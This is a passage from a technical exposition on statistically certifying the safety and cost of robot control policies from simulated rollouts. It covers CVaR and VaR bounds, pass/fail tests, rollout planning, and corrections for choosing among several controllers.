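The bounds on the mean, VaR and CVaR from a DKW band all hold whenever the true CDF lies within the band. One batch of rollouts therefore supports all three simultaneously at the full confidence level, without dividing δ among them. From the 100 rollouts in the running example, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the expected cost is at most 2.40 and that, at τ = 0.8, the VaR is at most 3 and the CVaR is at most 7.78.

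Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues brought this idea to model checking in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025). They knew of no earlier statistical model checking tool that handled anything except means (including probabilities). They use the band to bound quantiles, CVaR, higher moments and entropic risk. The MODES tool supports quantiles and CVaR from version 3.1.287, and can export the band for plotting.

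Splitting δ among separate methods can give tighter limits than using all of it for the band. The engineers could split δ = 0.05 equally among three dedicated methods: betting for the mean, the ranked list for the VaR, and betting on the excess over w = 1 for the CVaR. The limits would then be 1.81, 1 and 5.1, all lower than the band's, and would hold simultaneously with the same 95% confidence. But the engineers would have to choose the measures, τ, w and the bet size before the rollouts.

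Budde and colleagues also point out that the upper limit on VaR may stay above the true value even as the band narrows. For example, if a policy costs 1 half the time and 2 otherwise, its VaR at τ = 0.5 is 1, but a sound upper limit will usually be 2 however many rollouts the engineers add, because the slightest lowering of the CDF moves the quantile to 2. CVaR has no such jumps, so for any fixed τ its upper limit approaches the true value as n grows.

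The paper defines CVaR as the average of the lowest fraction t of outcomes, which are the worst outcomes when they are rewards but the best when they are costs. Applied directly to the running example with t = 0.2, the method would return an upper limit of 1, the cost of an ordinary successful run. Using that number as a tail-risk certificate would miss the failures entirely.

The same difference explains why their upper limit doesn't require an upper bound on the outcomes. The band moves a fraction ε of the probability to the top of the range, but an average over the lowest fraction t of outcomes excludes that part if t is at most 1−ε. In one of their test models, which has 17 billion states, 100 simulations gave an interval of 4.56 to 10.14 for the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes. With 1,000, the interval narrowed to 7.28 to 9.21. For the ordinary mean of the same quantity, the tool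 could give only a lower limit.

The engineers can get a cost certificate from such a tool by scoring each run as the ceiling of 10 minus its cost, so this method still needs a ceiling. The worst runs then have the lowest scores. A lower limit on the average of the lowest fifth of scores is 2.22, and subtracting it from 10 gives the same upper limit as before, 7.78, on the average cost of the worst fifth.

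### Testing the four bounds in MuJoCo

In their repeated-batch experiment, Vincent and colleagues tested each bound on one simulated robot, with τ = 0.7 for VaR and CVaR and δ = 0.2 throughout. They approximated each true value with a reference value from 10,000 separate rollouts.

| Measure | Robot | Set-up | Result with 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | Half Cheetah | no clipping needed | quite tight |
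| Expected cost | Ant | total cost clipped to between −40 and 0 | somewhat loose |
| CVaR | Swimmer | total cost clipped to between −6.5 and 2 | somewhat loose |
| Failure probability | Ant | failure if the torso leaves a set height range | quite tight |

Each policy was a fixed sequence of actions over 20 time steps. An optimizer produced each one by sampling 100 sequences, fitting a normal distribution to the best ten, and repeating this for ten generations. For the failure test, Vincent and colleagues tripled the default variation in the starting state, because the ant otherwise never left its permitted height range.

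The formulas account for much of the difference in tightness. At these settings ε is 0.090, so the ceiling has a weight of 9% in the limit on expected cost and 30% in the limit on CVaR. It has no weight in the limit on VaR, which is the 75th of the 100 sorted costs, not far above the empirical VaR, the 70th. With a DKW band, the limit would have been the 79th.

The settings are lenient for a safety certificate. With the stricter values δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, the CVaR bound from 100 rollouts would have equaled the clipping value of 2, regardless of how the swimmer performed.

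Each run in these tests began from a state drawn from a normal distribution and was deterministic from then on, which Vincent and colleagues attribute to limitations of the simulator. This doesn't weaken the theorems, which depend only on the distribution of the final cost. But the tests didn't include random disturbances during a run, such as gusts or slipping contacts, which could give the cost distribution a very different tail.

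Vincent and colleagues also compared their bounds on VaR, expected cost and CVaR with the coherent-risk bounds of Akella, Burdick and colleagues, those from the verification method of Cleaveland and colleagues, and those of Kolla and colleagues. The bounds of Vincent and colleagues were the least conservative in every test, though for expected cost and CVaR the evidence is only experimental and comes from one robot for each measure.

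Which method gives the lower limit on CVaR depends on the settings. On the running example with δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.7, the band gives 4.69 and the largest-cost method gives 8.11. With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, the band gives 10 and the largest-cost method gives 8.59.

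## Testing whether a safety requirement is met

Engineers often need a yes-or-no answer about a policy rather than a number. Someone has set a requirement, for example that the policy fail in at most 5% of runs, and the engineers must decide whether the policy meets it. Any of the upper bounds described so far can serve as the test. If C is the required limit and B is the upper bound computed from the rollouts, the rule is:

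accept the policy only if B ≤ C.

In the running example, 2 of 100 rollouts failed, so the upper limit on the failure probability at δ = 0.05 is 6.16%. The engineers reject the policy because this limit is above 5%, even though only 2% of the rollouts failed.

### Why an unsafe policy rarely passes

Suppose the policy is unsafe, so the true value P of the chosen measure is above C. If the test accepts the policy, then B ≤ C < P. A valid bound B falls below the true value in at most a fraction δ of batches, so an unsafe policy passes with probability at most δ. Vincent and colleagues use this argument for all four measures.

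False acceptances are usually rarer than wrong bounds. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) notes that a wrong bound doesn't cause a false acceptance if the test rejects the policy, or if the policy meets the requirement anyway. For example, a policy that fails in 4% of runs has a 1.7% chance of completing 100 rollouts without a failure. The upper limit on its failure probability is then 2.95%, which is too low, but accepting the policy under a 5% requirement is still correct.

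Comparing the observed failure rate directly with the 5% limit does not give this protection. If the engineers accepted every policy with at most 5 failures in 100 rollouts, a policy that fails in 6% of runs would pass 44% of the time. If they instead require the Clopper–Pearson upper bound to be at most 5%, that policy passes 1.5% of the time.

The proof works for any valid bound, so a loose bound makes the test stricter without making it unsafe. If the requirement were an expected cost of at most 2, a test using the band limit of 2.40 would reject the example policy, and a test using the betting limit of 1.70 would accept it. Both tests are valid, but the engineers have to choose one before they see the costs.

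### Two ways to test a chance constraint

A *chance constraint* requires a policy to succeed with probability at least τ, written Pr[g ≤ 0] ≥ τ, where g is the constraint function. For example, a 5% limit on failures is a chance constraint with τ = 0.95. A chance constraint is equivalent to requiring VaR(τ) of g to be at most zero. VaR(τ) is the smallest value at which the CDF of g reaches τ, so it is at most zero exactly when the CDF at zero is at least τ.

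The engineers can therefore run either of two tests:

- Sort the recorded values of g, find the rank k that bounds the VaR, and accept if the k-th smallest value is at most zero.
- Count the failures, compute the Clopper–Pearson limit, and accept if it is at most 1−τ.

Both tests always give the same verdict. The k-th smallest value of g is at most zero exactly when at least k rollouts succeed, so the first test allows n−k failures. The rule for choosing k makes n−k the largest number m with

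Bin(m; n, 1−τ) ≤ δ.

The Clopper–Pearson limit is at most 1−τ under the same condition, with the observed number of failures in place of m. For 100 rollouts, τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 99, and both tests allow one failure.

Both also require the same minimum number of rollouts, which is 59 for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. With fewer, even a batch with no failures would not pass.

With a continuous g, the engineers can also learn by how much the policy passes, which a list of successes and failures would not show. Suppose g is 0.5 meters minus the robot's smallest distance from a person during the run. If the 99th of 100 sorted values is −0.2, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the robot stays 0.7 meters or more from people in at least 95% of runs.

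Requiring the expected value of g to be at most zero could still allow the robot to come too close in half its runs, as long as it kept well away in the others. Requiring the CVaR of g to be at most zero is stricter than the chance constraint because it also accounts for how badly the worst runs violate the distance rule, but testing this requirement takes a known upper bound on g.

### How often a safe policy passes

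The limit on false acceptances doesn't guarantee that a good policy will pass. The probability that it does is the *power* of the test. With 100 rollouts, a 5% limit and δ = 0.05, a policy passes if it has at most one failure, which gives these probabilities:

| True failure probability | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91.0% |
| 1% | 73.6% |
| 2% | 40.3% |
| 3% | 19.5% |
| 4% | 8.7% |
| just above 5% | 3.7% |
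| 6% | 1.5% |

A policy with a true failure probability of 2%, well inside the requirement, would fail this test more often than it passed.

Factories have used the same kind of test for decades to decide whether to accept a shipment. An operating-characteristic (OC) curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true percentage of defective items. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes how four choices determine this curve: an acceptable quality level, a rejectable one, and a risk of error for each. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a shipment at the rejectable level, and corresponds to δ here. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a shipment at the acceptable level.

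### Choosing the number of rollouts

An inspection plan consists of a sample size n and the largest number of defective items, c, that still leads to acceptance. One of the standard methods in NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* is to specify two points on the curve of acceptance probability against defect rate, then solve for n and c. Engineers can plan a test of a robot policy the same way. The required limit on failure probability and δ give the first point. The second combines a guess at the policy's true failure probability, perhaps from tuning runs, with the chance of passing they want at that value.

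The next table gives the smallest plans for a 5% limit with δ = 0.05. The number of failures allowed is in parentheses.

| True failure probability | 80% chance of passing | 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 124 rollouts (2) | 153 rollouts (3) |
| 2% | 234 rollouts (6) | 311 rollouts (9) |
| 3% | about 600 | about 830 |
| 4% | about 2,700 | about 3,700 |

The number of rollouts needed depends mostly on the margin between the policy's true failure probability and the limit. Halving the margin from two percentage points to one requires about four and a half times as many rollouts. If the guess of this margin is too optimistic, the policy is more likely to fail the test, but the guarantee against false acceptance still holds.

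A slightly larger batch can also make a good policy less likely to pass. The test allows one failure for any n from 93 to 123, and two starting at 124. A policy that fails in 2% of runs has a 44% chance of passing with 93 rollouts, 29% with 123 and 55% with 124. The engineers should therefore pick the smallest n that allows a given number of failures. In the running example, 93 rollouts would have been better than 100.

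Roboticists rarely start from such a calculation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that the LBM team at TRI runs each policy 50 times per task and condition on hardware and 200 times in simulation, and that the team did not derive these numbers. They may be reasonable for comparing policies that often fail. But no policy could pass a 5% limit at 95% confidence with 50 runs, since the upper limit is 5.8% even with no failures. With 200 runs, the test allows up to four failures, and a policy that fails in 2% of runs passes 63% of the time.

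### What a rejection means

A rejection means the rollouts did not prove the policy safe. To show that it's unsafe, the engineers would need a *lower* confidence limit on its failure probability that is above 5%. With 2 failures in 100 rollouts, the 95% lower limit is 0.36%, so the data are compatible with a policy far better than required. The engineers would need at least 10 failures in 100 to conclude with 95% confidence that the policy breaks the 5% limit. With 2 to 9 failures, they can't conclude at that confidence level whether the policy meets the limit or breaks it.

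Tests of expected cost have the same gray area. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained five policies for each of fifteen simulated tasks and ran each policy for 2,000 fresh episodes. A task passed if the empirical Bernstein upper limit on expected cost, at δ = 0.1, was within the budget for all five policies. The average cost was within the budget on twelve tasks, but only ten passed. CarButton2 failed because its highest limit was 26.1, above the budget of 25, even though all five policies had average costs below the budget and the overall average was 18.4. The cost ceiling of 1,000 alone adds about 3.5 to every limit.

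After a rejection, the engineers can improve the policy or plan a larger test, but repeating the same test until the policy passes would invalidate the guarantee.

### The test on a simulated ant

Vincent and colleagues checked the false-acceptance guarantee on MuJoCo's four-legged ant. A run succeeded if the height of the ant's torso stayed between 0.5 and 1 throughout, and the requirement was a success rate of at least 70%. They generated 20 policies by choosing fixed sequences of actions at random, only some of which met the requirement.

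Each test used 10 rollouts and δ = 0.2. Under these settings, a policy passes if it fails in at most one rollout. Vincent and colleagues repeated the test 1,000 times for each policy, with fresh rollouts each time, and recorded how often the policy passed. They estimated its true success rate from another 1,000 runs.

The pass rates agreed closely with the curve calculated from the binomial distribution, and every policy that missed the requirement passed less than 20% of the time. They also plotted theoretical curves for larger batches, which become steeper as n grows. The binomial formula gives these values:

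| Rollouts | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the policy fails just over 30% of the time | Chance of passing if it fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 14.9% | 37.6% |
| 50 | 11 | 13.9% | 71.1% |
| 100 | 25 | 16.3% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 140 | 17.7% | over 99.99% |

Running more rollouts makes a safe policy more likely to pass, but it hardly changes the chance that a barely unsafe one passes, which stays below δ.

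The close agreement is expected, because the number of failures in independent rollouts is binomial by definition. The experiment mainly confirms that the simulator produced independent runs and that the code was correct. It provides less evidence about the other measures. For a CVaR requirement, the chance of passing depends on the whole distribution of g, so there is no comparable curve to check against.

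### How many accepted policies are unsafe

With δ = 0.2, an unsafe policy has at most a 20% chance of passing. The share of accepted policies that are unsafe can still exceed 20%, because it also depends on which policies people submit for testing.

Suppose that 90% of the policies submitted to the 10-rollout test fail 31% of the time, just over the limit of 30%, and the other 10% fail 10% of the time. The unsafe policies pass with probability 13.4% and the safe ones with probability 73.6%. Out of 1,000 submissions:

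| | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 121 |
| Safe | 100 | 74 |

About 62% of the accepted policies are unsafe, even though the test's guarantee holds. Using 100 rollouts would reduce this share only to 51% with the same δ, but to about 4% with δ = 0.01.

In this example, the unsafe policies miss the requirement by only one percentage point, so accepting them may do little harm. If the unsafe policies failed 60% of the time, they would almost never pass the 10-rollout test, and only about 2% of accepted policies would be unsafe.

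There is a simple upper limit on the share. The probability that a submitted policy is unsafe and also passes is at most δ, so

share of accepted policies that are unsafe ≤ δ / (share of submitted policies that pass).

If half of all submissions pass a test with δ = 0.05, at most 10% of the accepted ones are unsafe in the long run. In the example with 1,000 submissions, only 19.5% pass and δ is 0.2, so the formula gives an upper bound above 100%, which is no help.

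Haroon and Fleming measured the corresponding rate for a test of training data. Their method ranks recorded runs by how safe they appear and selects the best-ranked ones for training a policy. It then uses a random sample of 200 labeled runs to test whether at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, with δ = 0.1. If no selection passes, it issues no certificate. The benchmark's own cost records show which runs are really unsafe, so Haroon and Fleming could check every certificate. They repeated the sampling 2,000 times for each of three trained ranking models per task. Four of the tasks gave these results:

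| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a false certificate | Certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The guarantee applies to the third column, which stays below 10% on every task, but not to the last column. On Ant and PointGoal2, the selections available to the test contained too many unsafe runs, so the correct result was to refuse a certificate, which the test did at least 95% of the time. The few certificates it issued were all false and came from samples that happened to contain unusually few unsafe runs.

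Someone with a single certificate can't repeat the sampling 2,000 times, so Haroon and Fleming estimate the certification rate from the same 200 labels and divide δ by a cautious version of that estimate. They compared the result with the measured rate of false certificates in 40 combinations of task and ranking model. It was a correct upper limit on that rate in all 24 combinations where at least a tenth of samples led to a certificate, but in only 1 of the other 16, where certificates are rarer and more likely to be false.

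### Separate rollouts for safety and cost

Engineers may want to test a policy for safety and, if it passes, publish a bound on its cost. Vincent and colleagues recommend using a new batch of rollouts to compute the bound. A batch that passes the safety test has unusually few failures, so if failed runs tend to have high costs, the costs in that batch will be too low on average.

For example, suppose a policy fails in 4% of runs, with a cost of 8 when it fails and 1 when it succeeds. Its true VaR at τ = 0.97 is 8. With 100 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on that VaR is the largest recorded cost, which is too low only if no rollout fails. This happens in 1.7% of all batches. But the policy passes the safety test, with its 5% limit on failure probability, in only 8.7% of batches, and 19% of those have no failures. If the engineers use the same batch for both steps, 19% of the cost bounds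 they publish for this policy will therefore be too low, nearly four times the stated error rate of 5%.

With a second batch of rollouts, the error rate of the published bounds is 1.7% again, because the new rollouts don't depend on the result of the safety test. The engineers need the second batch only if the policy passes.

A single batch can still support a weaker guarantee. Even if the engineers reuse the rollouts, the probability that they publish a cost bound *and* it is wrong is at most δ, because withholding some bounds can't create more wrong ones. But a customer who sees only the policies that passed will usually want to know how often the published bounds are wrong, and that requires the second batch.

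## Choosing the best of several controllers

Engineers often have several policies to choose from, perhaps twenty from different training runs. They would naturally run each one in the simulator, compute an upper bound for it, and keep the policy with the lowest bound. Even if each bound holds with 95% confidence, the bound for the chosen policy can be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

### Why the lowest bound tends to be a lucky one

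Vincent and colleagues explain the problem with a thought experiment in which engineers run a fresh batch of rollouts for each of 100 identical policies and compute a bound from each batch. The bounds differ only because the random draws differ, so choosing the policy with the lowest bound does not give the engineers a better policy. It selects the batch with the luckiest draws, whose bound is the most likely to lie below the true value.

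Suppose 20 identical policies each fail in 4% of runs, and each gets 100 rollouts with δ = 0.05. A policy's Clopper–Pearson limit is too low only if its batch contains no failures, which happens 1.7% of the time. Such a batch gives the lowest possible limit, 2.95%, so the engineers choose a policy with such a batch whenever there is one. At least one of the 20 batches contains no failures 29% of the time, so the engineers publish a false limit at nearly six times the stated error rate.

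Pass/fail tests have the same weakness. With a 5% limit on failures and 100 rollouts, a policy that fails in 6% of runs has a 1.5% chance of passing. If someone submits 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 26%.

### How much confidence is left

Suppose there are m policies, each with its own batch of rollouts and a bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ. If all m bounds hold, the selected one must hold too, whichever it is. Therefore

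Pr[selected bound holds] ≥ Pr[all m bounds hold] ≥ (1−δ)^m.

The last step multiplies the m separate probabilities, which requires the bounds' errors to be independent. The policies themselves may be closely related, for example variations on one design, as long as the simulator makes separate random draws for each. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed confidence falls quickly:

| Policies compared | Guaranteed confidence in the selected bound |
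|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

The guarantee holds however the engineers choose a policy after seeing the results, whether they take the one with the lowest bound or the one whose motion looks smoothest.

The actual loss of confidence depends on how different the policies are. When all m policies have the same true value, the lowest bound holds only if every bound does. If each bound also has an error rate of exactly δ, the confidence is exactly (1−δ)^m.

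At the other extreme, suppose that the policies' cost ranges don't overlap. The policy with the lowest range is always chosen, so only its bound needs to hold, and the confidence remains 1−δ. Engineers who make no assumptions about the cost distributions can't rule out equal policies, so they have to plan for the larger loss of confidence.

### Dividing the error rate among the policies

The remedy is to compute each bound with a smaller error rate, δ′, chosen so that the selected bound still holds with confidence 1−δ. Setting (1−δ′)^m equal to 1−δ and solving gives

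δ′ = 1 − (1−δ)^(1/m).

Statisticians know this as the *Šidák correction*. For 20 policies and δ = 0.05, δ′ is 0.00256.

The *Bonferroni correction* is simpler still. The probability that at least one of m bounds is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate error rates, so it is enough to use

δ′ = δ/m,

which is 0.0025 in the same example. This argument adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, so it holds whether or not the errors are independent.

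Engineers might reuse random seeds across policies. For example, they might draw 100 floors with different friction values and run every policy on the same 100 floors, which makes the comparison fairer because no policy gets easier floors. Each policy's rollouts are still IID, but results for different policies are no longer independent, so Vincent and colleagues switch to a Bonferroni correction.

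Reusing seeds across policies often reduces the selection error. For example, 20 identical deterministic policies would have equal bounds, so choosing among them would add no error. But reusing seeds can also increase the error. Suppose one policy's bound is wrong only when the sampled floors are unusually dry, and another's only when they are unusually icy. The two bounds are then never wrong together, so the probability that at least one is wrong is the sum of their error rates, which is slightly higher than the Šidák formula gives.

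In practice the two corrections give nearly the same bounds. The next table shows what happens to the limits from the running example if the 100 rollouts belong to the winner among 20 policies, using Šidák and δ = 0.05:

| Measure | Limit for a single policy | Limit for the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 6.16% | 9.7% |
| VaR at τ = 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost (DKW band) | 2.40 | 2.85 |
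| CVaR at τ = 0.8 (DKW band) | 7.78 | 9.55 |

The VaR limit moves from the 96th to the 98th of the sorted costs but stays at 3, because the two are equal. The CVaR limit comes close to the cost ceiling of 10.

The correction counts every candidate equally, including those that would almost never win. Engineers can reduce the correction by using tuning runs to discard weak policies beforehand. Only the policies that enter the certifying comparison count toward m, provided that the comparison uses new rollouts.

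### Choosing a plan for a simulated hand

Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on the Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom, simulated in MuJoCo. The task was to turn an egg over in the hand and bring it to a target position and orientation, and the cost measured how far the egg was from that target.

A sampling-based planner produced 20 candidate policies. Each was a fixed sequence of actions over 100 time steps, planned for an egg with a density of 1,000 kg/m³ and a sliding friction coefficient of 1. In the evaluation, the simulator drew the egg's properties at random for each rollout:

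| Property of the egg | Value used for planning | Range in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Density (kg/m³) | 1,000 | 700 to 1,200 |
| Sliding friction | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Torsional friction | 0.005 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| Rolling friction | 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00014 |

Vincent and colleagues ran 30 rollouts of each plan and used them to bound its VaR at τ = 0.7 with δ = 0.2. They then selected the plan with the lowest bound and subtracted its true VaR from that bound. A negative difference means the bound was too low. They repeated the procedure 500 times, with and without the correction.

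Without the correction, more than 20% of the differences were negative, so the selected bound failed more often than its stated confidence allowed. The correction reduced the share of negative differences to below 20%.

The correction lowers the error rate for each plan from 0.2 to 0.011. Under the ranked-list rule for VaR, the limit is then the 27th of the 30 sorted costs instead of the 24th. (Bonferroni's 0.01 also leads to the 27th.) If the 20 plans had been identical and their costs continuous, the calculation would be:

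| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the limit | 24th of 30 | 27th of 30 |
| Chance that one plan's limit is too low | 16.0% | 0.93% |
| Confidence in the lowest of 20 limits | 0.840²⁰ ≈ 3% | 0.9907²⁰ ≈ 83% |

The real plans differed from one another, so the uncorrected confidence in the experiment was somewhere between 3% and 80%. The experiment shows that selection error can matter among realistic candidates, although it covers only one task and a lenient δ.

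### Certifying the winner on a fresh batch

A different approach is to choose a policy by any method, freeze it, and then run a new batch of rollouts for that policy alone. The new rollouts don't depend on how the policy was chosen, so the ordinary bound holds at the full δ.

This usually saves a great deal of work. Suppose the engineers want to certify at 95% confidence that the winner fails in less than 1% of runs, and its certifying rollouts contain no failures. With the Šidák correction, every candidate needs enough rollouts to meet the stricter error rate:

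| Policies compared | Rollouts for each, with the correction | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 20 | 594 | 11,880 |
| 100 | 754 | 75,400 |
| 1,000 | 983 | 983,000 |

The number of rollouts needed per policy grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of m, but the engineers must run that many for each of the m policies. Testing only the winner on a fresh batch takes 299 rollouts, however many policies were compared. If the engineers run 100 rollouts on each of 20 policies to pick the winner, the total is 2,299.

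A team with 11,880 rollouts could use 2,000 to choose a controller and the rest to test it. If the chosen controller failed in 10 of those 9,880 test rollouts, the upper limit on its failure probability would be 0.17%, far below the required 1%.

Like tuning runs, the winner's 100 rollouts from the selection stage can't count toward the certificate.

Unlike a bound from a fresh batch, the corrected bounds hold for all m policies simultaneously. The engineers can publish all 20 limits, or switch later to a policy with cheaper hardware, and the guarantee still applies. The correction is also the only valid option of the two if nobody can collect more rollouts. For choosing one policy when the simulator is still available, a fresh batch seems clearly better.

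### If the winner fails its test

Suppose the winner fails on its fresh batch and the engineers test the runner-up on another. Each test accepts an unsafe policy with probability at most δ, but the engineers now have two chances to make that error. With δ = 0.05, if both policies are unsafe, the probability of accepting one can reach 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If all 20 are unsafe and the engineers test them in turn until one passes, it can reach 64%.

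Engineers can prevent this by deciding in advance how many policies they will try and dividing δ among those attempts. With δ = 0.05, they could allot 0.04 to the winner and 0.01 to the runner-up. To certify a failure probability below 1%, the winner would then need 321 rollouts without a failure, and the runner-up 459. The total probability of accepting an unsafe policy is at most 0.05. If neither policy passes, the engineers stop seeking a certificate until they have planned a new search.

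*Fixed-order testing* runs each test at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them, but the engineers must stop at the first failure. It suits policies with a natural order of safety. Suppose four versions of a controller differ only in their top speed, from 0.5 to 1.1 m/s. The engineers test them from slowest to fastest, stopping if one fails, and deploy the fastest version that passed.

The engineers can accept an unsafe version only if they reach the first unsafe one in the order and it passes, which happens with probability at most δ. They must fix the order before the certifying rollouts begin. A wrong guess about which version is safest doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can end the procedure early with nothing certified. Fixed-order testing also can't certify a runner-up after the winner fails, because that failure ends the sequence.

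Holm's stepwise method is useful when the engineers want to approve as many of the 20 policies as possible. They rank the policies by strength of evidence and test the strongest at δ/20, the next at δ/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. This works because, if u of the policies are unsafe, the first unsafe one in the ranking is tested at an error rate of at most δ/u, and the chance that any of the u unsafe policies passes at that rate is at most δ. Holm's method approves at least as many policies as Bonferroni does, but it doesn't make a single winner easier to approve, because the strongest policy still has to pass at δ/20.

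### When the candidates can't be counted

Most policies come from an optimizer that adjusts continuous parameters, such as control gains or neural network weights. If the optimizer tunes them on a fixed set of simulated conditions, every possible setting is a candidate, including those it never tried. There are infinitely many settings, so δ/m is zero and no finite number of rollouts is enough.

An artificial example shows how large the selection error can become. Each policy in a class has a list of starting states, and it moves carefully if its starting state is on the list and crashes otherwise. For any list fixed in advance, 299 new rollouts will reveal the crashes. But an optimizer that is given the 299 sampled starting states can choose the policy that lists exactly those. That policy has no failures in the sample, yet it will crash in essentially every future run if the starting states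 vary continuously.

Computers store parameters with finite precision, so the engineers could count the possible settings. A controller with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ settings. With Bonferroni, certifying a failure probability below 1% would take about 2.2 million rollouts without a failure. This is just about feasible, because every policy in the class could share the same simulated conditions. A network with a million parameters would need 2.2 billion. The count is crude because it treats two settings that differ in the last decimal place as unrelated policies.

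Bounds that hold *uniformly* over a class of policies can use the similarity between neighboring settings. Vincent and colleagues cite a trajectory-optimization method by Lew, Bonalli and Pavone whose inequalities hold for all controls at once. Vincent and colleagues argue that separate bounds with a correction can be tighter when the number of policies is modest.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds replace the number of policies with a measure of how far the optimizer has moved. The engineers choose a probability distribution P over policies before the rollouts, called the prior. Afterwards the optimizer may choose any other distribution Q, and the robot runs a policy drawn at random from Q. For costs between 0 and 1, one standard form says that with probability at least 1−δ, for every Q at once,

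average true cost under Q ≤ average recorded cost under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q differs more from P. With 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.020 if Q equals P and 0.030 if the divergence is 10.

If P gives equal weight to 20 policies and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln 20. A Bonferroni correction adds the same ln 20 when it replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(20/δ) in a Hoeffding bound, so a PAC-Bayes bound resembles a Bonferroni correction that also works for a continuum of policies. In a continuum, however, Q can't put all its weight on one policy, because the divergence would be infinite. The certificate therefore covers the average over policies drawn from Q, and an individual policy may be worse.

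In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Iterative Stochastic Policy Optimization*, Kobilarov derives a related bound for an optimizer that updates a distribution over control parameters in rounds. It bounds the expected cost or collision probability under a new distribution using rollouts from earlier ones, before the robot has run any policy from the new distribution. The method weights each earlier rollout by the ratio of its parameters' likelihood under the new distribution to their likelihood under the old one. These weights can be extremely large, so the method dampens them with a logarithm.

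With costs between 0 and b and N earlier rollouts, the best choice of one tuning constant gives a margin of roughly

b √( 2 e^D ln(1/δ) / N ),

where D is the Rényi divergence between the new and the old distribution. For normal distributions with the same spread, D is the squared distance between their means in standard deviations. With 2,000 rollouts, b = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055 if the distribution stays put, 0.09 if it moves by one standard deviation and 0.40 if it moves by two. At three it exceeds 1, which makes the bound useless.

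Kobilarov tried this on a simulated point robot steering around obstacles, with 200 rollouts per round and a window of up to ten earlier rounds. The initial policy distribution led to collisions in about 30% of runs. As the optimizer improved the distribution, the upper bound on the collision probability fell below 10%.

The proof does not cover this use, because it treats the new distribution as fixed, whereas the optimizer computes it from the same recorded costs that enter the bound. This is the selection error again, now over a continuous range of distributions. A PAC-Bayes bound avoids it by holding for every Q at once. The curves are useful for monitoring progress, but a certificate would need either such a bound or new rollouts under the final distribution.

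Held-out certification tests the optimizer's final policy on a fresh batch of rollouts. Certifying a 1% limit on failure probability still takes only 299 rollouts without a failure, whether the policy has three gains or a billion weights. The more elaborate bounds are worth considering if the engineers can't run new rollouts, or if they want the optimizer to minimize the certified bound itself, which would turn the held-out rollouts into training data.

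### A random search over 459 controllers

Akella, Burdick and colleagues used their largest-cost bound on CVaR to choose a controller for the simulated three-robot task in the Robotarium. The controller had four adjustable parameters (three gains and a decay constant). They drew 459 random settings of these parameters and ran each 149 times. For each setting, they computed a 95% confidence bound on the CVaR over the worst tenth of runs, and they kept the setting with the lowest bound.

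The lowest bound was −0.149. The cost is again the robustness score with its sign reversed, so this suggests that even in the worst tenth of runs, the robots on average reached their goals and kept their distance with some margin.

Vincent and colleagues object that this procedure omits the correction for multiple policies, which it needs whenever the cost is random. They make the same criticism of Cleaveland and colleagues, whose verification method also includes choosing the least risky of several controllers. For the 459 settings, the general guarantee is only that the selected bound holds with probability at least 0.95⁴⁵⁹, or about 6 in 100 billion. The actual confidence is probably much higher, because the settings differ in quality, but the procedure does not establish a useful figure.

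The search's main theorem gives a different guarantee. With 99% confidence, the selected setting ranks in the best 1% of all possible settings. This guarantee needs no correction, because the probability that 459 random draws all miss the best 1% is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1%. Akella, Burdick and colleagues checked it by computing the bound for 20,000 random settings, and the selected setting was in the best 1%.

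However, the ranking uses the computed bound, which varies by chance with the 149 rollouts sampled, rather than the true CVaR. If all settings produced identical behavior, one of them would still rank in the best 1% by its bound, despite being no better than the others. The theorem therefore resolves the criticism only if the engineers want a well-ranked controller and don't rely on the value −0.149.

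With the correction, the same controller would still have been selected, and its bound would have been about −0.03 instead of −0.149, which is on the safe side of zero. Each bound assigns the worst possible score to a small fraction of runs, and the corrected error rate raises that fraction from 2% to 5.9%. Keeping it at 2% would take 451 rollouts per setting instead of 149. A fresh batch of 149 for the selected controller would have added only 0.2% to the 68,391 rollouts in the search.

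Akella, Burdick and colleagues also compared the selected controller's scores with those of the Robotarium's standard controller. The selected controller had a better VaR and a better CVaR over the worst tenth of runs, so the search probably found a real improvement, although the comparison had no confidence guarantee.

### A certificate for every policy at once

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, bound the simulator's random steps instead of counting policies. They study Markov decision processes, in which an action taken in one state leads to a random next state. There are finitely many states and actions, and the transition probabilities are unknown. The safety requirement is a chance constraint that keeps a run's total safety cost, in which later steps count less, within a budget.

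The method has four steps:

1. For every combination of a state and an action, draw n random next states and record how often each one occurs.
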